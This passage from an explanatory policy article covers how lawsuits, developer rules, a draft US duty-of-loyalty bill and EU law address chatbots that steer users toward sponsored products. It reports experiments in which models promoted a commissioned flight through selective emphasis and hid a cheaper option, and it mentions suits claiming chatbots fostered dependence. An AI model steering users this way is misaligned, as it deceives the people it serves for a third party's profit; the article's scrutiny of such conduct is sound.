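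Lawsuits have tested product liability more than consumer law. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the site's characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had contributed to his death. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging among other things that the company had designed ChatGPT to foster dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility.

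### What developers promise

Developers' own rules are in some ways stricter than the law. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. In the February 2025 version, steering included selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts, a description that largely fits the flight pitch. Companies that build on the models could adjust the models' behaviour but were not supposed to undermine users' interests and autonomy. When OpenAI announced adverts for ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that it did not optimise the product for the time users spend on it.

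The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in the same month lets operators restrict and customise Claude but not turn it against its users. It rules out false urgency and exploiting people's emotions. It also applies a version of the disclosure test, treating any influence that Claude would not be willing to reveal as a warning sign. Under the constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way a good friend is, by giving people something from the conversation. In February 2026 Anthropic added that its own Claude app would carry no adverts or sponsored answers. That promise doesn't bind other companies that use Claude, such as a travel company whose assistant runs on it.

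Neither document draws a sharp line between manipulation and ordinary promotion, and a travel company can reasonably ask its assistant to mention its partners. The flight-booking experiments suggest that neither company's models reliably stay on the right side of any such line. (Anthropic released Claude 4.5 Opus, which Wu and colleagues tested, before it published the constitution.)

An outsider can check some of these promises by moving the commission from one airline to another, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm what it optimises ChatGPT for without seeing its training targets and its rules for picking the winners of A/B tests. System prompts are usually hidden too. A regulator or auditor with access to prompts, training targets and test results could find out much more than one who can only talk to the chatbot.

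### A duty of loyalty

Some legislators want AI agents to owe the people who rely on them a duty of loyalty similar to that of lawyers and trustees. On 29 June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act for comment before introducing it (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation*, 2026). The draft covers agents that people authorise to act for them online, for example to book travel or manage accounts.

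The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes rules that would bar an agent from benefiting itself to the user's detriment, causing reasonably foreseeable harm, or acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that the user can see. Agents would need to register with the FTC before using large platforms, and the FTC could deregister providers that repeatedly broke the rules.

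For the sponsored flight, these duties require more than disclosure. An agent could earn money from affiliate links only if it didn't put its own interests above the customer's, and contract terms couldn't waive that duty. The records might also show that the agent had found a cheaper flight and not mentioned it. But the travel company's own assistant probably wouldn't have these duties, because it works for the seller and the customer never appointed it.

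The wording also arguably allows a chatbot to steer a reader towards a sponsored novel that suits her as well as any other, because she suffers no detriment. The chatbot could then choose among equally suitable novels by which sponsor paid the most. A stricter duty would forbid a payment to influence the advice at all, even between equally good options. That duty is easier to test, because an auditor only has to move the payment from one novel to another and see whether the advice changes, without deciding which novel was better for her.

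Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the bill would also change control of online platforms by requiring them to admit outside agents on the same terms as users. Companies are already fighting over such access. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. Opposition to the access requirement could easily defeat the bill's loyalty duties as well.

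The DSA Observatory (2026), which studies how the EU's platform law works, sees the root problem as a conflict between users' interest in their own autonomy and the provider's interest in their time, attention and money. A duty of loyalty addresses that conflict directly, but it may be hard to combine with some business models. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised this objection in 2019 to a similar proposal for social media companies. They doubted that a company could be loyal to its users while its shareholders profited from holding those users' attention.

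### Vague standards, free speech and the case for disclosure

Companies complain, with some justification, that they can't tell what the rules forbid. The law firm Goodwin (2025) observes that EU laws describe dark patterns with various verbs, including "coerce", "deceive", "manipulate" and "subvert", and that several authorities may pursue the same practice under different laws. The proposed Article 10 would add a broad ban without settling what manipulation is, which philosophers also disagree about. The blacklist is more useful to designers because it names particular practices. But it consists largely of website tricks, and none of its known entries covers writing more favourably about one flight than another.

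In the United States, the First Amendment is a more serious obstacle because it protects truthful advertising for lawful products. Under a test the Supreme Court set out in 1980, a government that restricts such advertising must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Courts more readily let governments require plain factual disclosures. They would probably strike down a law against describing a flight too warmly but uphold one that made the assistant reveal its commission.

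Disclosure also lets people who don't mind sponsored advice keep a free service, and it spares officials from deciding how much enthusiasm to allow. An overly broad ban could make assistants less likely to give useful opinions.

The main objection is that disclosure leaves users to protect themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the off switches in the EU proposal to cookie banners, which turned a legal protection into an obstacle course. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. The respondents were not a random sample, but their answers make it hard to claim that users would resent the stricter rule.

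Companies could also disclose payments to an auditor, since a traveller can do little with the news that an airline pays a commission. An auditor who knows every payment, reads the system prompt and sees the company's influence figures can work out whether the commission changes the advice.
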